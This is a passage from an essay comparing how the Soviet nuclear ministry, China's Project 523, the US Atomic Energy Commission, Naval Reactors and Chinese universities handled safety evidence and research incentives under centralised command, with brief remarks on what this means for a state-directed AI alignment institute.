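In Vienna that August, Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute presented the Soviet account to the IAEA. He blamed the operators for breaking rules and did not reveal the rod effect. The IAEA's advisers found his explanation plausible, did not look for alternatives, and largely repeated it in a report called INSAG-1. Some of the rules did not exist at the time of the accident. For example, INSAG-1 accused the operators of ignoring a ban on continuous running below 700 megawatts, but that ban was introduced only afterward.

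Some foreign specialists soon found that they could not reproduce the power surge when they put the Soviet data into their own models, so they looked for a mechanism missing from the Soviet account. INSAG-7 credits Western analysts with apparently being the first to suggest the rod effect in public. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987. The foreign specialists had incomplete data and no access to the ministry, but their careers did not depend on it.

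The ministry had begun to change its reactors long before that admission. Less than six and a half weeks after the accident, it announced that it would add absorbers, require a much larger margin and set the rods' upper position 1.2 metres inside the core. Steinberg's commission later observed that these measures were hard to reconcile with an official account that blamed only the operators.

### Steinberg's commission and INSAG-7

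Steinberg helped restart Chernobyl's surviving reactors and then joined the nuclear regulator, which put him in charge of a new investigation in 1990. Managers at NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him the recordings from the reactor, but the deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let his team copy them from the criminal case evidence, which was radioactive and kept in its own room.

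Steinberg insists that the ministry's own specialists did the "lion's share" of the critical research into the causes of the accident, some of it at his request. The people who understood the accident best worked for the organisation that had misrepresented it. They had the right answer within weeks, but their superiors presented a different one. Many of the specialists were willing to help once somebody with official authority asked for their results and intended to publish them. This is evidence that command research can produce more than flattery.

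INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and the weak regulator, and withdrew several accusations against the operators. It still criticised them for letting the margin fall too low and for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It did not settle what had started the surge. NIKIET had argued in 1990 that the rods alone could not have done enough damage and that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. Steinberg's commission was not convinced, because small changes in the starting data greatly changed the results of such calculations, and four years of research had produced no proof of another cause.

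Dyatlov thought INSAG-7 was still far too lenient on the designers. He said he had chosen the 700-megawatt figure himself because he expected to check some valves that needed plenty of steam. He also maintained that the operators had pressed the button calmly to shut down the reactor after the test, and Steinberg agrees.

Dyatlov's defence of the low margin is weaker. He calculated that because a change of 25 rods altered the void effect by 0.5%, the fall from 15 rods to eight added only 0.14% to an effect that was already 2.5 to 3%. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the void effect and leaves out the flaw in the shutdown. With 15 rods, the shutdown would have slowed the reaction a little from the start, but with seven or eight it sped the reaction up. He argues more convincingly that nobody had told the operators this.

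### Why nobody acted

Steinberg blames a ministry that no outsider could criticise, and much of the evidence supports him. The regulator approved a design that broke the regulator's own rules, and foreign analysts needed about a year to expose what Soviet officials had left out. But secrecy is only part of the explanation, because NIKIET had written to the plant directors about the rods. The directors had little power to act on the warning. Plants needed the designers' clearance for important decisions, even though the designers were not responsible for operating the reactors safely. Chernobyl's director also had no independent body to take the warning to.

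Money and manufacturing capacity mattered too. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so it could export more oil and gas, but its industry could not mass-produce the large steel vessels that its other main reactor type required. In 1967, planners considered three designs for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but they chose it two years later because its equipment was easier to obtain. According to Chernobyl NPP, the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on demonstrating that its nuclear plants were safe.

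Shortages explain the choice of reactor and the poor calculations better than they explain the delay in fixing known faults. Once the ministry had a reason to hurry, it could announce new rod positions and extra absorbers within weeks. These measures did have drawbacks, since the absorbers displaced some of the fuel and the rest had to be more highly enriched. Plants also rewarded their staff for producing electricity, which is much easier to measure than safety. The emergency system's designers gave priority to output too. They reserved a complete shutdown for a total loss of power to the plant, and otherwise preferred a controlled reduction, because the grid depended on the reactor.

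*Producing Power* (2015), by the historian Sonja Schmid, gives a more sympathetic account of reasonable people making contested choices under constraints. The RBMK used parts that Soviet industry could make, and it could produce plutonium if the military needed it. Its designers knew about its flaws but judged them unlikely to cause a serious accident. Schmid also describes two professional cultures, the secretive physicists of the weapons complex and the managers of the electricity industry. The physicists gave the operators enormous responsibility but did not trust them with everything they needed to know.

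Her account is a useful warning against hindsight and is compatible with much of Steinberg's. A reasonable judgement can still be wrong, which is why somebody else should check it. During the work on the hydrogen bomb, Kurchatov asked Tamm's group to check Zeldovich's calculations. No second group checked the judgement that an RBMK would never run at low power with nearly all its rods raised, and that judgement seems not to have been based on any calculation.

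## Project 523: a malaria drug found on military orders

Artemisinin, the basis of today's standard malaria treatment, came from a secret Chinese military programme. The army and the national science commission opened a meeting in Beijing on 23 May 1967 to plan a search for new malaria drugs, and the programme was code-named Project 523 after the date. By then the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent campaign against supposed enemies of communism, had stopped most Chinese research. The project's scientists had poor equipment and could not publish, and their superiors wanted a drug quickly. They found a very good one, but they knew much less about its dangers than its benefits.

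### Orders from the army

Malaria parasites in Southeast Asia had become resistant to chloroquine, the standard drug, and the disease was disabling soldiers on both sides of the Vietnam War. North Vietnam asked China for help in 1964. According to Yan, in *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao's China*, Mao answered that "solving your problem is also solving ours", and China itself had around 10 million infections a year. The project aimed to find drugs to treat resistant malaria, ways to prevent it, and mosquito repellents (Fortune, 2015).

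Sources disagree about the project's size. Liang, who worked on the structure of artemisinin, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artemisinin’s Rocky Road to Globalization* both give more than 60 institutes and about 500 researchers. The World of Chinese's *The 1500 Year War* (2017) also gives over 60 institutes, but up to 3,000 scientists over 13 years. Yan counts more than 70 institutions by 1971. The figure of 500 may leave out people who joined only briefly.

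The army's backing gave the scientists some protection. Faurant (2011), in *From bark to weed*, reports that officials promised to shield them from the Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, but that some scientists still hid their notes in old books in case the officials lost power.

### From 2,000 recipes to sample 191

The project's first plan included qinghao, or sweet wormwood, the plant that later yielded the drug. It was fifth on a 1967 list of traditional remedies to investigate. Li and Zhang (2019), in *青蒿素*, a history of the drug by two Peking University scholars, found no record that anyone followed this up. A colleague of the professor who wrote the list recalled that they had meant to study qinghao next, but the Cultural Revolution removed them both from their work.

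By 1969 the project had screened thousands of substances without success. That January its office asked the Institute of Chinese Materia Medica in Beijing to join, and the institute put the chemist Tu Youyou in charge of its group. She was at first the group's only member, according to *青蒿素的发现和发展* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), a review from the same institute. In three months she collected more than 2,000 recipes from old medical books, folk medicine and experienced practitioners, and chose 640 for a booklet that the office could pass to other institutes.

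The researchers tested extracts on mice infected with a rodent form of malaria and measured how much each extract reduced the parasites. A pepper extract reduced them by 84%. In the summer of 1969, Tu and two colleagues took pepper preparations to the island of Hainan, where treated patients felt better but still had parasites in their blood. The regional office gave Tu a commendation anyway, so at least in this case a negative result did her no harm.

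In 1970 an arsenic mineral stopped the parasites completely but was too poisonous to use, and an alcohol extract of qinghao achieved 68% inhibition. Then the work stopped. Yan blames a political campaign that took over the institute, while Yuan and colleagues say the military laboratory running the mouse tests had become too busy. In May 1971 the institute asked to leave the project, but the Ministry of Health refused. The refusal was probably the programme's most useful order, since a group free to choose its own topics could reasonably have given up after two years with so little to show.

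Tu's new group set up its own mouse tests. Tu (2011) recalled in *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* that the group evaluated more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs in all. Qinghao now did worse than before, reducing parasites by 12% in July and 40% in September. Tu went back to the old texts and noticed that the fourth-century physician Ge Hong had told malaria patients to soak qinghao in water, wring it out and drink the juice. Most herbal recipes called for boiling. Tu wondered whether heat was destroying the active substance, and switched to extraction with ether at a low temperature. The group also removed the acidic part of the extract, which was toxic and had no effect on the parasites.

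On 4 October 1971 the resulting sample, number 191, cleared essentially all the parasites from infected mice. It also worked in monkeys that winter. The new method had changed both the temperature and the solvent, and ether dissolves the fat-soluble active substance better than alcohol does. Tu's reading of Ge Hong led to the right experiment, but the lower temperature may explain only part of the improvement.

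### The first people to take the extract

No drug factory was available to make enough extract for patients, so the group made it in household water vats. Some of its members fell ill from breathing solvents in badly ventilated rooms, and Tu developed toxic hepatitis.

In safety tests, tissue from a few animals given the extract then showed possible damage. The institute's pharmacologists wanted to repeat the tests until they were sure the extract was harmless, but repeat tests did not settle whether the extract or an existing illness had caused the damage. The malaria season was approaching, and missing it would have delayed the work by a year. In July 1972 Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves and spent a week under observation in hospital. Five more people took it afterwards. The doctors found no clear harm, and the institute approved a trial in patients. Yuan and colleagues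 say that later work traced the suspected damage mainly to the animals themselves.

Between August and October the group treated 21 patients in Hainan, and doctors at a Beijing hospital treated nine. Eleven of the Hainan patients had vivax malaria, nine had the deadlier falciparum form, and one had both. Tu (2015) says in her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin*, that all 30 treatments succeeded. The project's bulletin that November instead reported efficacy of "over 90%" in Hainan and called the extract promising but in need of improvement.

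In November 1972 Tu's colleague Zhong Yurong isolated crystals of the active substance, artemisinin. In the first trial of the pure drug, in 1973, tablets clearly helped only one of five patients with falciparum malaria. The researchers found that the tablets were too hard to dissolve properly, and put the powder into capsules instead. These worked in three patients with vivax malaria, but then the season ended.

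In May 1974 researchers in Shandong province had good results against vivax malaria with crystals they had extracted themselves. That autumn a team from Yunnan province, which also had its own crystals, found only three patients to treat, so the project's office asked Li Guoqiao, a doctor from Guangzhou, to take over the trial. Zhu writes in *李国桥* that Li had injected himself with malaria parasites in 1969 to test whether acupuncture worked against the disease. In the winter of 1974–75 Li successfully treated 18 patients with the Yunnan crystals. Fourteen of them had falciparum malaria, so the trial settled the question that the hard tablets had left open.

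### Checking without journals

The project could do without journals partly because its tests were quick and cheap. A mouse experiment took days, and a blood sample showed whether a patient still had parasites. Counting parasites comes close to the independent test that keeps researchers honest in the yes-men model. Mao had promoted traditional medicine since the 1950s, but the tests could still show that a traditional remedy such as pepper did not work.

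The army also had little use for a flattering report, since its Vietnamese allies would have kept falling ill. Project 523's users needed to take the drug it produced, whereas a Soviet institute could claim large savings from a motor that nobody adopted.

The project was secret, but its institutes shared results fairly openly with each other. Tu presented the animal results to the other institutes in March 1972 and answered their letters asking for details. An institute in Shandong province repeated the work with local plants and reported in October that its results agreed. The Yunnan institute heard about qinghao at the end of the year and had its own crystals by April 1973. These institutes answered to the same office as Tu, so they were not outside critics, and they knew what result to expect. But that knowledge could not make parasites disappear, and the institutes used their own plants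 and animals.

Tu's group had used qinghao plants from around Beijing, which contain little artemisinin. The Yunnan researchers bought a batch that turned out to come from Sichuan and contained about ten times as much as their local variety. This richer supply helped keep the project going when extraction in Beijing ran into difficulties in 1973 and 1974. Tu's institute again prepared to give up, and the health minister criticised it. By November 1978, 45 organisations had worked on qinghao and treated 6,555 patients, 2,099 of them with artemisinin itself.

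### What secrecy cost

Removing the professor who had put qinghao on the 1967 list may have delayed the discovery by several years, but he might have boiled the plant like everyone else. Several researchers told historians that they might have screened qinghao and failed to notice anything special. This is speculation, but in an open field, somebody who had read Ge Hong might have heard about these failures and suggested a reason for them.

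The scientists published artemisinin's structure in 1977 under a collective name, and the first account in English followed in 1979. Collective authorship later made it hard to say who deserved credit. Yan recounts that when the American malaria researcher Louis Miller asked at a 2008 meeting in Shanghai who had discovered artemisinin, nobody could tell him. In 2011 the Lasker Award, a leading American medical prize, went to Tu alone. Radio Free Asia's *Scientist's Award Defended* quotes Li Ying, who had helped develop the drug, objecting that all earlier prizes had gone to the whole team. Tu has a strong claim to the decisive step, since her group was the first to obtain an extract that reliably worked. But her colleague Yu Yagang had picked out qinghao as a candidate in 1970, Zhong isolated the crystals, and the first good evidence that the drug worked against falciparum malaria came from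 Li Guoqiao's patients.

Foreign acceptance took much longer than the discovery. At talks in Beijing in 1981, Chinese and World Health Organization (WHO) experts agreed that data on toxicity and on how the body processes the drug were inadequate. In 1982, foreign inspectors toured Chinese factories and found none that met American manufacturing standards. Faurant, who worked for the French company that licensed an injectable form in 1990, recalls that the company had to rewrite the whole technical file and pay for new animal studies. He describes the Chinese trials as little more than uncontrolled distribution by village health workers. This seems too sweeping, because the project's office trained trial staff to count parasites and take temperatures in the same way. However, uniform measurements do not replace a comparison group.

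White, Hien and Nosten (2015), in *A Brief History of Qinghaosu*, put more of the blame for the delay on foreign institutions. The WHO's tropical disease programme and the US Army chose a version of the drug that Chinese chemists had already made and rejected, and they neglected the oral and intravenous forms on which doctors now rely. Researchers elsewhere in Asia stopped waiting and tested the Chinese products themselves, and their results quickly confirmed the Chinese claims. The WHO first unequivocally recommended artemisinin combinations in 2006, 27 years after the first English paper. White and colleagues write that during the 1990s the continued use of older drugs that no longer worked was killing millions of people, mostly African children. Secrecy caused part of the delay, but much of it came after China had shared its results.

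### Showing a benefit and ruling out a rare harm

Thirty patients were enough to show that the extract worked. If its true cure rate had been 90%, all 30 would have been cured only about 4% of the time. But if none of the 30 had a serious side effect, that would rule out only harms that affect more than about one patient in ten. The eight healthy volunteers provided even weaker evidence of safety. If a harm affected three people in ten, there would be a nearly 6% chance that none of the eight would have it.

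By 1978, 2,099 patients had received artemisinin. A trial group of that size can rule out only harms that affect more than about one person in 700, and only if the doctors looked for them and recorded every case. Yuan and colleagues put current use at more than 100 million treatments a year, so a harm at that rate would affect more than 140,000 people annually. Navaie describes the same evidence-of-absence problem in AI.

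Project 523 was therefore mostly a search for a benefit, and its safety research was its weakest part. The Hainan trial went ahead with a question about toxicity still open because time was short. This was a defensible choice for people with a deadly infection. A large trial in African children later found that an artemisinin derivative reduced deaths from severe malaria by 22.5% compared with quinine. Suppose a tenth of patients die on the older drug. The newer one would then save 22 or 23 patients in every thousand, so even if a side effect killed one in every thousand, the drug would still prevent far more deaths than it caused. The same risk would be much harder to justify in healthy people who take a drug as a precaution.

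Later studies did find dangers in animals. Repeated high doses of the oil-based injections damaged parts of the brain stem in rodents and dogs, though nobody has confirmed this in humans. Artemisinin also killed rat embryos at between 1/400 and 1/25 of the dose that kills half of adult animals. The drug had looked very safe because the lethal dose in mice was about 75 times the effective one, but that usual safety measure doesn't account for harm to embryos. Doctors long avoided giving these drugs in early pregnancy. Yuan and colleagues mention a group of 83 pregnant patients with no drug-related harm, which by the 3/*n* rule excludes only harms more common than about one in 28. White and colleagues report growing evidence that the drugs are safe in early pregnancy too.

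Openness does not guarantee that anyone will act quickly on a rare harm. The US Army's own search for a malaria drug produced mefloquine, which the military gave to its soldiers for nearly 25 years. Its side effects include hallucinations, paranoia and suicidal thoughts. Yan notes that the Pentagon and health professionals knew about these effects, but American regulators did not issue their strongest warning until 2013.

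Drug resistance was a slower danger, and Chinese military scientists anticipated it. Artemisinin leaves the body quickly, so malaria often returned after a short course. In 1982 Zhou Yiqing and Teng Xihe of the army's medical academy proposed combining it with a longer-lasting drug to delay resistance. The national committee in charge accepted the proposal and paid for the first work. China approved the combination in 1992, but artemisinin drugs were still sold on their own, often in fake or substandard versions. In 2006 the WHO pushed for a ban on single-drug treatments, too late to prevent resistance. By 2015 White and colleagues had reported resistant parasites from the coast of Vietnam to the border between Myanmar and India.

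## Two American programmes: civilian reactor safety and naval reactors

The United States had a free press and an elected Congress, yet its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also tried to keep unwelcome reactor safety results quiet. In the same years, the US Navy ran its reactors under one very powerful admiral, Hyman Rickover, and had no reactor accidents. Milton Shaw, who controlled the AEC's reactor safety research from late 1964, had been one of Rickover's aides.

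### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants as well as for licensing the plants. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, near Detroit. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. According to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, by the historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, the AEC refused to give this report to the governor of Michigan and approved construction by three votes to one. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later took over the AEC's licensing work.)

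The warning came out because the commissioner who voted against the permit had told a congressional committee about it. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the panel's reports on licence applications public. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted after two pieces of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant. The accident did not seriously threaten the public.

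### What emergency cooling has to do

In the usual American design, losing the cooling water stops the chain reaction, but the fuel stays hot because the radioactive material left by fission keeps decaying. This decay produces a small percentage of the reactor's full heat. The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which a utility ordered in 1963, was designed to produce 1,600 megawatts of heat for 515 megawatts of electricity. At that ratio, a plant supplying 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,100 megawatts of heat, and even 1% of that, 31 megawatts, could melt the fuel if no water carried it away. An emergency core cooling system uses tanks, pumps and sprays and is meant to put water back on the fuel in time.

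Until the mid-1960s, emergency cooling was only one precaution among several, because engineers trusted the containment building to hold even if the fuel melted. Larger reactors produced more heat after shutdown, and the AEC's experts began to doubt that the building would hold. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a large reactor. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC nevertheless issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than Oyster Creek, which did not start operating until 1969.

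In *Containing the Atom* (1992), a volume in the NRC's history series, Walker describes how the AEC handled the first warnings. In 1966 the advisory committee drafted a strongly worded letter calling for better emergency cooling and vigorous research. The commissioners asked the committee not to send it, partly because they feared the public would misunderstand it. They offered to set up a task force instead. Half of the task force's twelve members came from industry. Its chairman, William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warned the committee that this might make the report too optimistic. Ergen and a minority of the members considered writing a dissent but settled for changes to the text.

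In a report published in October 1967, the task force admitted that a containment building might fail after a meltdown. The AEC announced the report with a press release that did not mention this. The AEC also withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to obtain.

### The Idaho tests

The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in the Idaho desert in which researchers would deliberately break a coolant pipe. While LOFT was being built, researchers ran cheaper experiments on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power plant. In four of these "semiscale" tests in November and December 1970, they let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. High-pressure steam blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching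 the core.

The tests did not show that real systems would fail, because the model had only one cooling loop. Real plants had two to four, so emergency water might have reached the core by another route. But nobody had predicted the result, which meant that something important was missing from the AEC's calculations, its main evidence that a meltdown would not happen. One scientist who worked on the tests felt fairly sure that water would reach the core in a real plant, but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

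Researchers at Oak Ridge also found problems with the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers claimed that the tubes would not fail below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). In the Oak Ridge experiments, the tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F. Brittle tubes could shatter and let the core collapse into a mass that water could not cool. The tubes might also swell by more than 100%, compared with at most 60% in industry tests, and block the flow of water.

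### Shaw's control of the research

Shaw decided which of these questions to fund. The AEC's licensing staff needed the answers but had no research budget. Shaw's superiors and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were impatient for a commercial breeder reactor, and when the budget tightened, he moved money towards breeders. Annual spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. After the semiscale tests, the head of the licensing staff's review learned that technicians had taken the model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would also soon lose their jobs unless more money arrived.

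Shaw had brought Rickover's standards with him. He stopped work on LOFT when it was about a tenth complete and required its parts to meet much stricter quality rules. This was sensible, because if a poor pump failed during an experiment, nobody could be sure what the experiment had shown. But the standards were so high that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps, and construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970. Researchers had planned to run the test in the winter of 1968, but by early 1970 the AEC expected the main experiments no earlier than late 1974.

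Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) holds Shaw largely responsible. The laboratory's scientists could not see why standards meant to protect a submarine crew should apply to a short experiment in a remote desert. Walker also blames the contractor's weak management, a change in LOFT's purpose and federal budget cuts during the Vietnam War.

Shaw also intimidated people. At a dinner for the managers of the laboratory's contractor, he told them how badly they had done. The contractor's president, Chuck Rice, replied by praising them. There was a meeting the next day about whether to fire Rice, but he kept his job. Many staff came to believe that management was getting rid of people who disagreed with it. The layoffs are weak evidence for this, because budget cuts would have caused some anyway. But staff were afraid enough that in 1972 scientists from the laboratory met a reporter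 from the magazine *Science* secretly at night, on a back street in Idaho Falls, before driving to one of their homes to talk.

### How the results came out

The contractor reported in February 1971 that the semiscale tests indicated "little or no cooling". The AEC tried to keep this inside the agency and did not even tell the Joint Committee. The timing was awkward because dozens of licence applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. But two members of the Joint Committee heard about the results while visiting Idaho. Seaborg hastily wrote to the committee, which released his letter, and on 26 May *The Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page. This was about six months after the first test, whereas the Soviet nuclear ministry kept its control-rod flaw from the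 public for more than three years.

On 19 June the AEC issued interim safety rules without waiting for its own reviewers to finish. The rules set a temperature limit of 2,300°F for the fuel tubes and required manufacturers to assume that emergency water injected early in an accident would be lost. A few plants would have to reduce power by 2% to 8%. The findings had changed what the regulator required, but William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, told the AEC privately that his staff were not sure the limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle.

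The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, made similar criticisms in public. In July it published a report that contained no new data but explained the tests in terms that journalists could use. The report predicted that emergency cooling would probably fail in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. In December the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant, north of New York City, announced that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant it.

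The AEC held national hearings on emergency cooling to avoid repeating the same argument for every plant. The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Sixty citizens' groups took part together, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as their technical adviser. According to the Union, these were the first public hearings to let outsiders examine how the AEC made safety decisions. Walker and Wellock report that the testimony revealed disagreement among the AEC's own experts about the interim rules. The AEC had always had internal critics, but the hearings gave them a public forum that Shaw did not control. In December 1973 the AEC announced its final rules, which had small but important changes from the interim ones.

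The dispute, and others over radiation limits and the environment, damaged public trust in the AEC, which promoted the industry it regulated. Congress abolished the agency through the Energy Reorganization Act. The NRC, created on 19 January 1975, took over regulation, and a separate agency took over research and development.

The Union had probably exaggerated the danger. F.A.S. Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975) describes a year-long outside review that found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, although the reviewers wanted more safety research. When LOFT eventually ran with a nuclear core, Time reported that emergency water reached the core and cooled it from 516°C to 149°C. One success in a small reactor cannot rule out failure in a large one, but it counts against the Union's prediction. The AEC's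 officials may therefore have been right that their reactors were safe, but in 1971 they lacked the evidence to know this and were hiding what evidence they had.

A separate regulator can also lose some of its independence later. Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC* reports that the agency's mandate and its relationship with the executive branch changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in four decades. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues found that recent reforms had made the NRC more efficient, but warned that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

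### Rickover's programme

Naval Reactors, the organisation that Rickover led, looks like a poor place to find honest safety research. It is part of the military and does much of its work in secret. It is also responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design to disposal, so it sets safety requirements for reactors it designed, as the Soviet ministry did.

Its record is nevertheless excellent. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), American naval reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the accident rate below about one in 1,800 reactor-years. This is strong evidence, but a fleet of 100 reactors at that upper limit would still have an accident about every 18 years. The record also covers only reactor accidents, and the Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s.

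Several of the naval programme's practices make it harder for staff to tell superiors only what they want to hear. Contractors put their technical recommendations in writing after other specialists have reviewed them, and try to base them on technical need rather than headquarters' preferences. Leaders ask for minority opinions. If nobody offers one, managers must examine the proposal critically themselves and cannot treat silence as agreement. The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to face the consequences of an early mistake.

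None of this required a gentle superior. Shaw had learned his bullying manner from Rickover, so the Navy's engineers presumably reported bad news to a man who might well shout at them. The difference may be that Rickover understood reactors well enough to tell a careful objection from a poor one. A leader who orders an alignment institute to deliver in five years would find it much harder to tell them apart.

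### The SUBSAFE rules

The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and to help a flooded submarine reach the surface. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until independent inspectors had recertified it.

SUBSAFE divides authority over the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or help it to surface. If a shipyard wants to fit a seawater valve that differs slightly from the specification, the programme manager, who has to worry about cost and schedule, may not accept it alone. The engineers with authority over the technical requirements and a separate organisation that verifies compliance must also approve the exception. Sullivan (2003), who held the technical authority, described the programme to a House committee in *Statement of Rear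 Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Because a delay is obvious at once and a weak pipe joint may not be, this arrangement resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people.

The shipyard must also produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For the valve, this could include records of its material and the result of a pressure test. An experienced welder's assurance that the joint is sound would not be enough. Auditors check each submarine's records before certification and also audit the organisations that do the work. Any later job inside the SUBSAFE boundary needs new authorisation and its own documents, so that a careless repair cannot invalidate the original certification unnoticed.

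By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost only *Scorpion*, in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13. The improvement cannot all be attributed to SUBSAFE, because the earlier losses include primitive boats from before the Second World War. Still, no certified submarine sank in those 40 years, which is hard to explain if the inspections were only paperwork.

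### The Columbia board's comparison

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and NASA's managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers saw no need for them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had decided the strike was not dangerous long before anyone began to analyse it.

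The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. NASA's programme manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule, and NASA waived its requirements more easily than the Navy did. The safety offices at NASA's field centres received most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors had criticised this in 1990, and NASA never fixed it. NASA had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, but the board's interviews suggested that dissenting opinions still had difficulty reaching top management.

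Since 1996, Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, while NASA had not used its accidents to train new engineers and future managers. The board concluded that an independent technical authority should control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

NASA already knew about the Navy's methods. A joint team had been studying them since August 2002, and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which covered SUBSAFE, appeared six weeks before the accident. That was too little time to reorganise a large agency, but NASA had heard similar criticisms of its safety offices for 17 years.

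The board was not wholly detached from the Navy. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, was a retired admiral, and the Naval Reactors Historical Association lists five people from the naval nuclear programme on the board's support team. The board's findings about NASA deserve more weight than its praise of the Navy because they came from a seven-month investigation of an accident.

### Mature engineering and an elected Congress

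Copying these rules would not necessarily make a central AI project safe, because the rules depend on knowing what to check. The Navy's engineers understood how pipes leak and welds crack, so they could write a requirement, measure the part and send somebody to audit the measurement. Nobody can yet write a comparable requirement for honesty in an AI system. Shaw's experience with LOFT supports this objection. He applied naval standards to an experiment meant to find out what happens in an accident, and the standards helped to delay its results.

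The objection applies less to the rest of the Navy's system. The nuclear safety programme began with *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear-powered warship, when the engineering was far from mature. An organisation can require minority opinions before it has settled technical standards. It can also prevent the person responsible for the schedule from deciding whether the safety evidence is good enough.

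The Navy's programme also answered to Congress, which controlled its money and could question its officers. Rickover commanded his engineers, but he could not stop a congressional committee from asking about his orders. A ruler without rivals would not face questions from such a committee, and could abolish a technical authority that gave unwelcome answers.

Elected oversight did not reliably favour safety, though. The Joint Committee objected to the AEC's secrecy in 1956, but by 1971 it was pressing the agency to license plants faster and develop the breeder. The semiscale results became public, and then affected licensing, because people with different interests could act without the AEC's permission. They included journalists looking for a story, campaigners who wanted to stop new licences, and a licensing board that had to decide on one plant. The Joint Committee also helped by releasing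 Seaborg's letter, even though it had been complaining about the kind of delays that followed.

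## Chinese research targets and state-directed AI safety work

China is the closest present-day case to an alignment institute that answers to a single leader. Its government has set targets for scientists for decades and now orders tests and standards for AI safety. It also has no equivalent of the congressional committees, newspapers and licensing boards that made the American reactor tests public. Chinese researchers still have more freedom than researchers at such an institute would have.

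### Cash for papers

Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying researchers $25 for each paper in a journal listed in the Web of Science, an international index. The university published more of these papers than any other in China for seven years in a row in the 1990s, and other universities copied the scheme. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examined 168 reward policies from 100 universities and found payments of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. By 2016, the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000, about five times a professor's average annual salary.

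The scheme's one real strength was that a university president who couldn't judge a physics paper could leave the judgement to foreign editors and referees, who had no reason to please the president. But referees rarely repeat an experiment, and a payment per paper favours work that is quick to write up. A professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in one crystallography journal, mostly by finding new crystal structures, and collected more than half of all the rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009. The structures may well have been correct, but he had little reason to try anything harder.

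Many universities later replaced flat payments with a scale based on the journal's rank. In 2016 a *Nature* paper earned on average 44 times as much as one in *PLOS One*, a less selective journal, so a project with a one-in-forty chance of reaching *Nature* had a slightly higher expected payment than a certain *PLOS One* paper. This rewarded ambition, though the payment still depended on the journal rather than the finding. The leading universities also cut their rewards for papers in lower-ranked journals, while ordinary universities, which needed those papers more, kept paying for them.

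The money's effect on Chinese science as a whole is harder to determine. Papers in the index grew about 18-fold between 1995 and 2013, but research spending grew 34-fold, which could explain the increase even without the rewards. Published corrections by Chinese authors rose from two in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, much faster than the number of papers. Some of those corrections were probably honest, but retractions are a worse sign. In 2023 publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers worldwide, a record, and most had authors in China. Many came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or worthless manuscripts to people who need publications.

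Patents had a similar problem. Local governments subsidised applications, sometimes by more than the applicant had to pay. If an application costs 2,000 yuan and the subsidy is 3,000, the applicant makes 1,000 yuan even if nobody ever uses the invention. Soviet inventors, by contrast, had to claim that their inventions would save money.

### The Hanxin chip

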